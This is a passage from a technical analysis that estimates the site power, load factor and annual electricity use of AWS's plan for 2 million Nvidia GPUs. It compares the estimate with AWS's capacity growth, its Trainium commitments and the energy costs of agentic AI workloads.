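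This is well below the 7 GW estimate, again perhaps because of how Huang counted GPUs. The companies planned to use Vera Rubin for the first gigawatt. A Rubin rack draws at least 2.6 kW per package, excluding cooling, so even 4 million Rubin packages would need more than 10 GW.

If Huang was counting dies, as he did in his keynote the following month, 10 GW would power 2 to 2.5 million packages at 4 to 5 kW each. Two million packages would then need 8 to 10 GW. He may also have been using a rule of thumb from Blackwell Ultra, which needs about 2.5 kW of site power per package.

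The 10 GW plan never became a firm contract, so Huang's ratio has not been checked against a finished project. In December 2025, Kress told investors that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no definitive agreement, according to Fortune (2025). By the end of January, Nvidia had paused the plan and was discussing a smaller investment, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nvidia’s $100 Billion OpenAI Bet Shrinks and Signals a New Phase*. eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026) reported in February that the companies had replaced the plan with a $30 billion equity investment.

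Supermicro's blueprint is a more direct check because it describes hardware that customers can order. It allows 5 megawatts (MW) for 1,152 Rubin GPUs in 16 racks. At 227 kW each, the racks account for 3.6 MW. Supermicro doesn't break down the 5 MW, but adding Epoch AI's 14 percent for other computing equipment and applying its PUE of 1.2 gives almost exactly that total.

At Supermicro's 5 MW per 1,152 GPUs, 2 million Rubin GPUs would need 8.7 GW. The formula's working values give 7.4 GW for the same GPUs. Most of the difference comes from Supermicro designing for nearly the highest rack power and allowing more for everything else.

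Epoch AI's ratios give 5.9 GW for 2 million Blackwell Ultra GPUs, or 2.09 times their rated power, compared with 4.9 GW from the formula. The ratios come from the older Blackwell rack and imply about 154 kW for a Blackwell Ultra rack, close to its reported peak. Epoch AI has also used a simpler multiplier of 2.5, which would give 7 GW. This is probably too high for AWS, because 2.5 is close to the 2.44 that Epoch AI calculated with a PUE of 1.4.

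| Source of the figure | Site power per GPU package | Site power for 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Blackwell Ultra | 2.1 kW | 4.2 GW |
| Huang's 10 GW ratio, counting packages | 2.0 to 2.5 kW | 4 to 5 GW |
| Epoch AI's ratios, Blackwell Ultra | 2.9 kW | 5.9 GW |
| **The formula, mostly Rubin** | **3.5 kW** | **7.1 GW** |
| Supermicro's blueprint, Rubin | 4.3 kW | 8.7 GW |
| Huang's 10 GW ratio, counting dies | 4 to 5 kW | 8 to 10 GW |

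The 7 GW estimate lies between the figures for Blackwell Ultra and Supermicro's higher figure for Rubin, as expected for a mix of generations. This doesn't prove that the estimate is right, because several of the figures depend on the same Nvidia reference designs.

The spread is also normal for estimates of data center power. Epoch AI expects its estimates of a data center's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. That factor would put a 7.1 GW estimate in a range of about 5 to 10 GW. Epoch AI's six estimates for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, ran from 139 to 190 MW per building, even though it could use satellite images and several other sources. AWS has not said which buildings will house its 2 million GPUs, so a narrower range would be hard to justify.

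## Testing the estimate against AWS's own building plans

AWS is probably building enough capacity for the 2 million GPUs, but with little to spare. This depends on how much power capacity AWS already has, which Amazon doesn't publish. Its statements imply at least 8.8 GW at the end of 2025, while an outside estimate is about 15 GW. The GPUs would fit alongside everything else AWS has agreed to run if the total were 15 GW, but not if it were 8.8 GW.

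### How much capacity AWS already has

Amazon describes how fast its capacity is growing. In Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), from October of that year, Jassy said that AWS had added more than 3.8 GW in the previous 12 months and had doubled its capacity since 2022. Those two facts set a minimum:

1. Capacity doubled, so AWS added as much after 2022 as it had in 2022.
2. It added at least 3.8 GW after 2022, because it added that much in the last year alone.
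3. It therefore had at least 3.8 GW in 2022, and at least 7.6 GW in October 2025.

AWS added more than 1.2 GW in the last quarter of 2025, according to *AWS reports record expansion in 2025* (Oladimeji, 2026). That raises the minimum at the end of the year to 8.8 GW.

The true total is almost certainly higher, because the minimum assumes that AWS added nothing between 2022 and late 2024. Each gigawatt it added in that period raises the total by 2 GW. If AWS added 1 GW a year for two years, it had 11.6 GW in October 2025.

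*Powering AI*, a report from the bank Barclays (Thompson, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026), reached a higher figure using Amazon's water use. Amazon disclosed that its data centers withdrew about 9.5 billion liters of water in 2025 and used 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 79 TWh for the computing equipment. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.15 gives a total of 91 TWh, the figure Barclays published. The analysts then assumed that the equipment ran at 70 percent of its capacity on average, which implies about 13 GW of IT power, or 15 GW of site power.

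The 70 percent utilization figure is the weakest input. At 85 percent, the same electricity use would imply about 12 GW of site power. The method also fails if Amazon's two water figures cover different sets of buildings. But if the 91 TWh figure is right, AWS had well over the minimum, because using that much electricity in a year would take 10.4 GW even with equipment running at full power the whole time.

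The Barclays figure also fits Amazon's statements. If AWS had 15 GW in October 2025, it would have added 7.5 GW since 2022, with 3.8 GW in the last year and 3.7 GW before that, which is plausible. Counting individual sites can't yet show whether the figure is right. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and AWS's share of the rest is unknown.

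### How much it plans to add

In his 2026 letter to shareholders (Amazon, 2026), Jassy wrote that AWS had added 3.9 GW in 2025 and expected to double its total capacity by the end of 2027. In July, he said AWS was on pace to have twice its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027 (Fierce Network, *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*, 2026).

Doubling from the end of 2025 means adding 8.8 GW in two years if AWS started from the minimum, and 15 GW if it started from the Barclays figure. "2025" could also mean October 2025, when Jassy first set the target. In that case, AWS would have to add at least 6.4 GW in 2026 and 2027, because it had already added 1.2 GW by the end of 2025.

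Adding 15 GW over two years would require about 7.5 GW a year, nearly twice the 2025 pace. Amazon's spending makes a large acceleration plausible, because D'Innocenzio reports that capex will rise from $128 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2026. But part of the increase reflects higher memory prices, and the total also covers robots and satellites.

The evidence for 2028 is about spending and demand rather than gigawatts. On the October 2026 earnings call, Jassy said capex would be "meaningfully more in 2027" and that Amazon had planned it for the next eight to ten quarters (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Those plans run to about the end of 2028 or early 2029, which covers the whole period of the GPU plan. The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026) quotes Jassy as saying that capacity is largely sold out for 2027, along with "a good chunk"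 of 2028.

### What else needs the power

The 2 million GPUs need about 7 GW of site power, with a range of 5 to 10 GW. They will share AWS's new capacity with three other large uses.

**The March GPUs.** At the earlier working values, a million Blackwell Ultra GPUs need about 2.5 GW of site power and a million Rubin GPUs need about 3.7 GW. A million GPUs of both types combined would need roughly 3 GW.

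**Trainium for OpenAI and Anthropic.** In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said that OpenAI had committed to about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, ramping up from 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to 5 GW. The results give no completion date for either. The table below assumes that AWS supplies 3 of the 7 GW by the end of 2027 and the rest in 2028, which is probably faster than the real schedule.

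**Ordinary cloud services.** AI brought in just over $25 billion of AWS's $169 billion in annualized revenue in July 2026, according to the call transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The rest came from databases, storage, websites and other services that also need servers. AWS's capacity in 2022, before the AI boom, was between 3.8 and 7.5 GW. If the power for ordinary services grows 15 percent a year from that base, it will rise by about 2 GW in two years and 3 GW in three.

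| Site power added after 2025 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| August plan, 2 million GPUs | 3.5 GW | 7 GW |
| March plan, 1 million GPUs | 3 GW | 3 GW |
| Trainium for OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 GW | 7 GW |
| Ordinary cloud growth | 2 GW | 3 GW |
| **Total need** | **11.5 GW** | **20 GW** |
| New capacity, starting from the 8.8 GW minimum | 8.8 GW | 13 GW |
| New capacity, starting from 15 GW | 15 GW | 22.5 GW |

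Only half of the August plan appears under 2027, because AWS has until the end of 2028 to install the rest. The 2028 capacity figures are based on the assumption that AWS keeps building at its 2026–27 pace.

AWS must have had about 11.5 GW at the end of 2025 for its capacity to match its need at the end of 2027. To match a year later, it must have had a little over 13 GW, or it must build faster in 2028. Both starting points are plausible, but neither leaves much margin. If the GPUs need 10 GW, the total need for 2028 rises to 23 GW, slightly more than even the higher capacity figure.

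Several of these inputs could be off by a gigawatt or more. Anthropic's 5 GW is an upper limit, and some of it may already be in use, because AWS was running nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips for Anthropic in October 2025. But if the Trainium contracts specify IT power, the 7 GW would require about 8 GW of site power. The table also leaves out Trainium chips for other customers and for Amazon itself.

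AWS expects to use each server for five or six years, and it can free some power by retiring old ones. But the buildings that house the old servers may lack the liquid cooling that Nvidia's newest racks require.

CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy expects demand to exceed capacity in 2026 and 2027, and that he called the demand for 2028 "striking." So AWS is unlikely to have much unused power before the GPUs arrive.

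### More chips, or bigger ones?

Obtaining the GPUs looks much easier than powering them. Amazon received 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026, and more than half were Trainium, according to its first-quarter results, so at most about a million were Nvidia GPUs. The March and August plans add up to 3 million Nvidia GPUs over 2026 to 2028, or an average of a million a year. AWS may therefore need only slightly more Nvidia GPUs each year than it was already receiving.

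Most of the growth comes from each GPU needing more power. With the same allowances for cooling and other equipment, one GPU in the original 120 kW Blackwell rack needs about 2.1 kW of site power, a Rubin GPU about 3.7 kW and a Rubin Ultra about 4.2 kW. The new capacity needed for a million GPUs a year would therefore rise from about 2 GW to about 4 GW. The cost of each GPU is also rising.

Amazon's totals support this. If all 3.9 GW that AWS added in 2025 had gone to the 2.1 million chips, each would have had about 1.9 kW, compared with the roughly 3.5 kW per GPU that the August plan needs. The comparison is rough, because the two periods differ by three months and the chips included many Trainiums, which may use less power than Nvidia's GPUs.

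AWS may install about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027, when the two plans overlap, which is more than the yearly average. If AWS kept installing AI chips at its October 2026 rate of one every 14 seconds, or 2.25 million a year, two-thirds of them would be Nvidia GPUs. For Trainium chips to remain the majority, AWS would have to install more than 3 million chips in total that year, or about one every 10 seconds.

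Trainium chips are also becoming more capable, so the number installed each year is a poor measure of growth in computing power. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and twice the memory. AWS could install fewer Trainium chips in 2028 than in 2026 and still add far more computing power.

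### Does Trainium replace Nvidia GPUs?

Trainium already does work that AWS would otherwise have given to GPUs. In his shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium should save Amazon tens of billions of dollars in capex a year, which is a saving only if AWS would otherwise have had to buy other chips. He also wrote that Trainium2 offers about 30 percent better value than comparable GPUs, and that Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, uses Trainium for most of its inference. The value comparison is Amazon's own, but large customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium by April 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

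AWS added 2 million GPUs to its Nvidia plans four months after those commitments grew, which suggests that Trainium is not simply replacing Nvidia GPUs. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on 1 December AWS chief executive Matt Garman repeated the 2 million figure and said AWS already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs. Many customers have software written for Nvidia's chips, and Jassy expects some to keep choosing them for as long as he can foresee. Total demand is growing fast enough for AWS to add both kinds of chip.

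Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs still compete for electricity. In October 2025, Jassy said that Amazon was "not constrained in any way in buying Nvidia," according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). If AWS can get the GPUs but doesn't have enough power, every gigawatt used for Trainium could have run about 280,000 GPUs instead. OpenAI's 2 GW of Trainium alone could have run about 560,000, more than a quarter of the August plan.

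If buildings are finished late, AWS has reasons to give Trainium priority over Nvidia's GPUs. Jassy expects Trainium to earn a higher profit margin on inference than other companies' chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to specific amounts of it. But AWS may have promised many of the 2 million GPUs to customers too, since Jassy said in July that customers were signing contracts of at least five years for most of AWS's new AI capacity.

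Two changes could shift the balance between Trainium and Nvidia GPUs at AWS by 2028. Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside AWS from the end of 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Those chips would run on other companies' power, leaving AWS's own for its GPUs. Amazon has also released software that lets developers run existing programs written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework, on Trainium without rewriting them. This makes it easier for AWS to replace GPUs that arrive late or cost too much.

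### Signs of a delay

A delay would show up in AWS's construction before its GPU orders. Jassy told investors in July that Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before servers are installed, but buys the servers only a few months before they go into use. AWS must therefore start the buildings for its late-2028 GPUs by about the end of 2026, though it can decide on many of the GPUs as late as 2028.

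Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 announced data center projects of over 100 MW each. Uptime expects half of them to be built, and half of those to reach their planned power, so only 25 percent of the planned power would ever be used. This forecast is too pessimistic for AWS, because many of the projects come from developers without AWS's money or customers, and the 25 percent appears to leave out the power used by projects that open at a smaller size than planned. But it is a good reason not to count an announced AWS campus as finished capacity.

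Four signs would suggest that the GPU plan is slipping:

- **AWS adds less than about 1.1 GW a quarter.** That is the slowest average pace at which it could double its capacity between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027. Starting from 15 GW, it would need about 1.9 GW a quarter. In 2025 it averaged just under 1 GW.
- **Amazon changes the target.** It could move the date past the end of 2027, or stop saying that it is on track.
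- **Few Nvidia GPUs arrive in 2027.** If AWS is still installing a chip every 14 seconds at the end of 2027, and more than half are still Trainium, it will have installed at most about 1.1 million Nvidia GPUs that year. It would then have to install nearly 1.4 million in 2028 to complete both plans.
- **AWS rents capacity from neoclouds**, newer companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. Jassy said in October that relying on them cuts a cloud provider's operating margin by about 35 percentage points compared with leasing data centers long-term. AWS would have little reason to accept that unless its own buildings were late.

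## How agentic and physical AI change the load

AWS and Nvidia emphasize agentic AI and physical AI in their plan. The kind of work the GPUs do affects how close to maximum power they run over a year and how many CPU servers AWS has to power alongside them. It doesn't change the maximum power the GPU racks can draw, so the 7 GW estimate stays the same.

### One agent task, step by step

A chatbot usually answers a short question with one call to a model. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test makes many calls:

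1. The agent software sends the model the request and a list of tools, such as file search or a command line.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for example a command to open a file.
3. The software runs the command, often in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage anything else. This step mostly uses CPUs.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model.
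5. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

An agent's context, which is the conversation so far, grows with every round. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and an agent's model has to process the same tokens repeatedly. To avoid repeating the calculations, servers keep the intermediate results in a key-value cache, usually in GPU memory.

In real use, coding agents take in far more text than they write, and nearly all of it comes from the cache. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The average request took 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls, though half of all requests needed no more than two tool calls. In a typical model call, the model used about 119,000 tokens from the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214.

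GitHub's Copilot agent has a similar pattern. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), its median call has 68,000 tokens of context and 247 tokens of output, compared with 750 to 1,050 tokens of context and 80 to 105 tokens of output for chat. The agent's context is about 65 to 90 times as long as chat's, while its output is only two to three times as long.

For agents, a GPU's memory can matter as much as its speed because all that context takes up space. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that the cache grows with each round and stays in memory for the whole session. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) found that agents work in bursts with a median length of about 20 seconds, then may wait for a long test or a person's approval. The GPU can serve other users during the wait, but the server must keep the waiting agent's cache in GPU memory, move it elsewhere or recalculate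 it later. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, servers recalculated 3.8 tokens lost from the cache for every new token they processed.

### Tokens and energy per task

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each. An agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a model answering a coding problem in one round. Energy use rises much less, because most of the extra tokens come from the cache.

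A rough energy estimate is possible from the totals in *TraceLab*. They work out to about 1.34 million cached tokens, 60,000 newly processed tokens and 4,800 output tokens per request. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates, lists 39 watt-hours (Wh) per million cached tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Putting these together:

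**energy per request = 1.34 × 39 + 0.06 × 390 + 0.0048 × 1,950 ≈ 85 Wh**

More than half of that comes from reading the cache, and no provider discloses how much energy this takes. If a cached token needs between 1 and 25 percent of the energy of a new one, the total is about 40 to 160 Wh. Bahi gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. That figure is based on a single analyst's estimate, and Bahi counts it among the least certain values in the database. A short chat answer takes about 0.34 Wh, so an agent task probably uses a few hundred times as much energy.

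Direct measurement gives a higher figure. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the power of a whole server with two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs while it ran a coding agent. The model was fairly small, but the server averaged about 830 Wh per task over 50 tasks, mainly because it worked on one task at a time. Commercial services process many users' requests together, which spreads the energy over more work. In the same study, raising the load from 1 to 16 chat requests per second cut the energy per token by more than two-thirds.

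### What the Vera CPUs are for

CPUs used 24 percent of the power in that experiment and GPUs used 56 percent. The GPUs together drew about 800 watts while the model was running and 150 watts while tools were running. Their average was 785 watts, so tools must have been running for only a small part of the time.

The CPU's share depends heavily on the task. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, tested five types of agent on a server with Nvidia's Grace CPU and H200 GPU. They counted only the energy used above the idle level:

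- **Coding agent:** CPUs used 10 to 16 percent of the energy with up to eight tasks running together, and 33 percent with 128 tasks.
- **Searching a large document collection:** CPUs used 61 percent.

Running code took up to 65 percent of the coding agent's time on this server, compared with 25 to 38 percent on another server with a slower GPU. As GPUs get faster, CPUs become the bottleneck. These results may overstate the CPU's share for large commercial models because the tests used small ones. Two of the researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

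Nvidia's Vera CPU is meant to relieve this bottleneck. Amazon describes it both as the host CPU inside a GPU system, where it supplies the GPUs with data, and as a standalone processor for running sandboxes, tools and data preparation. Buck adds that agents need CPUs to retrieve context and test code.

Nvidia's rack power figures already include the host CPUs, but standalone CPU racks would add to the load. The GPU racks draw about 5.6 GW at the working values, so CPU racks drawing a tenth as much would add about 0.6 GW of site power, including cooling.

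AWS hasn't said how many Vera CPUs it will install, and the sandboxes don't have to be near the GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes running on more than 20 clusters across two clouds. Some agents also run their tools on the user's computer. The 7 GW estimate therefore excludes standalone CPU racks.

### Physical AI and Amazon's robots

Physical AI divides its computing between the data center and the robot. Amazon says that its robotics division is adopting three Nvidia products for warehouse automation: Omniverse, a platform for 3D simulation; Isaac, software for developing and training robots; and Jetson, a family of small computers that fit inside machines. Developers typically use such tools in this order:

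1. **Simulation.** Engineers build a virtual warehouse and let many copies of a robot practice in it at once, faster and more safely than in a real building.
2. **Synthetic data.** The simulator produces camera images of packages in different positions, lighting and states of damage. It can label each object automatically, because it put the object there.
3. **Training.** GPUs train the robot's model on these images and on recordings from real robots.
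4. **Testing and use.** Engineers copy the model to the robot's onboard computer and test it in a real warehouse. Its mistakes show them what to simulate next.

Only the first three steps need data center GPUs. The model on the robot has to react quickly even if the network fails, so it runs on an onboard computer. These computers are not part of AWS's cloud infrastructure and shouldn't count toward the 2 million GPUs. A million 100-watt onboard computers would draw only 0.1 GW in total, from the warehouses' electricity supply.

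Some of the simulation may also fall outside the 7 GW estimate, because rendering realistic images can be done on the smaller G-series GPUs, which the estimate leaves out.

Simulation and training could make the load steadier, because engineers can run them at night or whenever GPUs are free. But Amazon has not published how many GPUs or how much power its robotics work uses.

### Is the shift real, or marketing?

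The evidence that use of agentic AI is growing is fairly strong. Amazon reported in October that the number of tokens Bedrock processed had grown nearly 17-fold in a year, and that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock had grown nearly sevenfold. Millward reports that customers of AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined.

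A move to agents would increase token volume, but that increase exaggerates the growth in computing. If an agent task uses 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat, turning just 1.6 percent of chats into agent tasks would raise token volume 17-fold with no increase in requests. Most of the new tokens could come from the cache, and Amazon doesn't say whether its total includes cached tokens.

Bedrock is also weak evidence about Nvidia GPUs in particular, because most of its inference runs on Trainium. The number of agents deployed is a poor measure of how much customers use them.

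Large customers describe needs that fit the agentic label. In Buck's post, the monitoring company Datadog says it will use Rubin systems to train and run models that investigate software failures. Salesforce expects Nvidia's software to manage its caches better and make fuller use of its GPUs. Both statements appear in Nvidia's promotional material, and neither company says how many GPUs it needs.

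Agents could certainly use this much capacity. If a billion people each delegated one 150 Wh task a day, the tasks would draw about 6 GW on average. If the same people each asked 20 short chat questions a day instead, the questions would draw about 0.3 GW.

The case for physical AI is much weaker. The robotics example comes from Amazon itself and includes no figures for revenue or computing. Physical AI may become a large use of GPUs by 2028, but little of its load has been measured so far.

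Neither AWS nor Nvidia has published a split of GPU use by workload. The closest figure comes from Jassy, who said, as reported by Millward, that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. That figure measures revenue instead of GPU use, includes revenue from Trainium chips, and doesn't separate agents from chatbots. A split would also be hard to define, because an agent that searches for new drugs could count as agentic AI, scientific discovery or enterprise automation.

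### Training and serving are becoming more alike

For estimating power, the split between training and serving (running models for users) matters more than the labels "agentic" and "physical." Agents are making that split less clear. Developers improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Generating the attempts is part of training, but it is inference, as serving is.

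The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training the model on 6,144 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for 22 days, then using about 10,500 for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. The second stage took more than twice as many GPU-hours as the first. For each GPU that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated attempts, so about 80 percent of the GPUs in that stage were doing inference.

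A busy training site may therefore draw power much as a busy serving site does, except that developers can keep attempts running around the clock, while user demand rises and falls during the day.

### How hard the GPUs run

Published load factors use different maximums. Some researchers divide average power by the equipment's rated power, and others divide it by the highest power the site reached. The second method gives a higher result.

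*From Servers to Sites* (2026) modeled a 240-server site using real inference traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The site's average draw was 0.63 megawatts, which was 84 percent of its own peak but only 53 percent of the 1.19 megawatts it would have drawn with every server running at its rated power.

The 7 GW estimate is the sum of the racks' rated power, so its load factor must also be based on rated power. Utilities often plan on a similar basis. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) says that operators typically contract for the highest power a site could theoretically need, even though average demand is much lower.

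*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data for servers with eight H100 GPUs. Even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76 percent of the servers' rated power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) cites a lower average of 62 percent from the same research group. It uses a whole-site load factor of 70 percent in its high scenario, which allows for more AI work.

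The GPUs that Luo and colleagues tested averaged 65 percent of their rated power with one coding agent and 67 percent when serving 16 chat requests a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers in which power peaked about 21 percent below its rated level for inference, compared with 3 percent for training.

A GPU's power doesn't fall in proportion to its use, because it draws power even when idle. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) tracked 756 GPUs at a university for a month. One type drew about 110 watts when idle with a model loaded, and 35 watts with no model loaded. Companies that serve models keep them loaded so that they can answer quickly. Even so, the university's GPUs used only 42 percent of the energy they would have used running constantly at rated power.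 AWS's GPUs should use a larger share, because AWS rents them to paying customers and has sold most of its capacity for 2027.

*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) used job records to estimate the power of 155,410 GPUs at the Chinese company Alibaba over 185 days. Average power was 82 percent of the peak. That share would probably have been higher if the fleet had stayed the same size, because demand grew by 39 percent over the period, while power varied by only about 6 percent within a typical day.

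Load factors vary more among general data centers. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) gives figures above 67 percent for data centers in the UK and above 52 percent for hyperscale sites in Texas. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) assumes 90 percent for planning.

| Source | Workload | Share of rated power | Share of own peak |
|---|---|---|---|
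| Newkirk and colleagues | Demanding training | Up to 76% | |
| Luo and colleagues | Coding agent, GPUs only | 65% | |
| Luo and colleagues | Busy chat serving, GPUs only | 67% | |
| *From Servers to Sites* | Azure inference, modeled | 53% | 84% |
| Lei and colleagues | University cluster, GPUs only | 42% | |
| Li | Alibaba's fleet, modeled | | 82% |

### A range for load factor

A reasonable load factor for the 2 million GPUs is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.80:

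- **Working value, 0.70.** If 40 percent of the GPUs do training at 76 percent of rated power, and 60 percent do serving at 65 percent, the average is 69 percent. The 40/60 split is a judgment based on Jassy's statement about inference revenue.
- **Low, 0.55.** If 70 percent of the GPUs do serving at 53 percent of rated power, and the rest do training at 62 percent, the average is 56 percent.
- **High, 0.80.** A Rubin rack in its higher-power setting, running at 76 percent of 230 kW, would draw 175 kW, or 83 percent of the assumed 210 kW. A value of 0.80 allows for some idle time.

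The working value is optimistic, since Newkirk and colleagues measured at most 76 percent for training. AWS's full order book is the main reason to use it. None of the measurements comes from a Rubin rack, so a year of metered data from AWS's first Rubin sites would be better than any of them.

With 7.1 GW of site power, a load factor of 0.70 gives an average load of about 5 GW once all the GPUs are running. The low and high load factors give 3.9 and 5.7 GW.

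If AWS plans for a maximum below 7.1 GW, the estimate must use a higher load factor, or it will understate average power. With a 6 GW supply, the same 5 GW average would be a load factor of 0.83.

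## Annual electricity use and where the supply can come from

Once all 2 million GPUs are running, they would use about 43 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, roughly what New Zealand's power plants generate. Other reasonable assumptions give 24 to 70 TWh. The world produces far more electricity than that, so the harder problem is delivering about 7 GW to particular sites by the end of 2028. Amazon's nuclear contracts will supply only part of that power by then, and a gas turbine ordered today would probably arrive too late.

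### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

With 7 GW of site power and a load factor of 0.70, annual electricity use would be 7 × 8.76 × 0.70 = 42.9 TWh, using the energy formula given earlier. The table shows the results for the full ranges of both inputs.

| Site power | Load factor 0.55 | Load factor 0.70 | Load factor 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 24 TWh | 31 TWh | 35 TWh |
| 7 GW | 34 TWh | **43 TWh** | 49 TWh |
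| 10 GW | 48 TWh | 61 TWh | 70 TWh |

The extremes are unlikely because both inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction, so about 30 to 60 TWh is a more realistic range. If "2 million GPUs" refers to GPU dies, the central estimate falls to 21 TWh.

AWS won't use this much in 2027 or 2028, because it will still be installing GPUs. If it installs them at an even pace, an average of a quarter would be running during 2027, using about 11 TWh, and three-quarters during 2028, using about 32 TWh. The first full year at 43 TWh would be 2029.

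### How large is 43 TWh?

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects data centers worldwide to increase their annual electricity use from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The AWS plan would account for about 9 percent of that growth.

The most detailed forecast for the United States is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report starts from shipments of servers and AI chips, estimates how much power each type draws, and adds cooling and other equipment. It estimates that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030.

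| Compared with | Total | 43 TWh as a share |
|---|---|---|
| World data centers, 2025 | 485 TWh | 9% |
| World data centers, 2030 forecast | 950 TWh | 5% |
| US data centers, 2024 | 192 TWh | 22% |
| US data centers, 2028 forecast | 464 TWh | 9% |
| US data centers, 2030 forecast | 649 TWh | 7% |
| All US electricity, 2025 | 4,195 TWh | 1% |
| All world electricity, 2025 | 28,600 TWh | 0.15% |

The US rows assume AWS puts every GPU in the United States, which it hasn't said it will do. The national total comes from Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*, and the world total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust to* (2026).

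One percent of US electricity is large relative to the annual growth in demand. US demand rose by 2 percent in 2025, and data centers caused around half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Their share was about 41 TWh, so this plan alone would use roughly as much electricity as all US data centers added to demand that year.

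Estimates of annual data center electricity use differ by more than AWS's whole plan would use in a year. McCarthy (2026) reports an Energy Institute figure of nearly 313 TWh for the United States in 2025, while E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* gives 256 TWh from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank.

Forecasts differ even more. In 2025, the IEA forecast that US data centers would use 425 TWh in 2030, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. That is less than the Berkeley forecast for 2028. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments, and forecast 521 to 843 TWh for 2030. The IEA's world forecast has barely changed. Its November outlook puts data center use at roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030,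 IEA warns* (2026).

The plan is also large compared with AWS's own electricity use, although estimates of that use conflict. If AWS used 91 TWh in 2025, as Barclays estimates, the plan would increase its use by nearly half. But the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the combined use of AWS, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company at only 110 TWh in 2024. Both estimates rely on Amazon's water data.

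If AWS's electricity use grew by 20 percent in 2025, the Barclays figure of 91 TWh for that year implies about 76 TWh in 2024. That would leave 34 TWh for the other three companies, but Google alone reported about 31 TWh for its data centers. AWS therefore probably used much less than 91 TWh in 2025, and the new GPUs could roughly double its consumption. Lower use would also mean that AWS had less than 15 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and so less available for the GPUs.

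### How a data center gets its power

A data center needs a physical supply and someone to buy the electricity from. Companies combine these in several ways:

- **Grid connection.** Power lines and a substation link the site to the grid. The connection agreement sets the most power the site may draw.
- **Utility contract.** The local utility sells the electricity at regulated rates or under a special contract. For a very large customer, it may build new power plants.
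- **Power purchase agreement (PPA).** The data center company buys electricity directly from a power plant's owner, usually for 10 to 20 years at an agreed price. The plant can be far from the data center.
- **Plant on site.** Generators next to the data center supply it directly. Engineers call this "behind the meter" because the power doesn't pass through the utility's meter.

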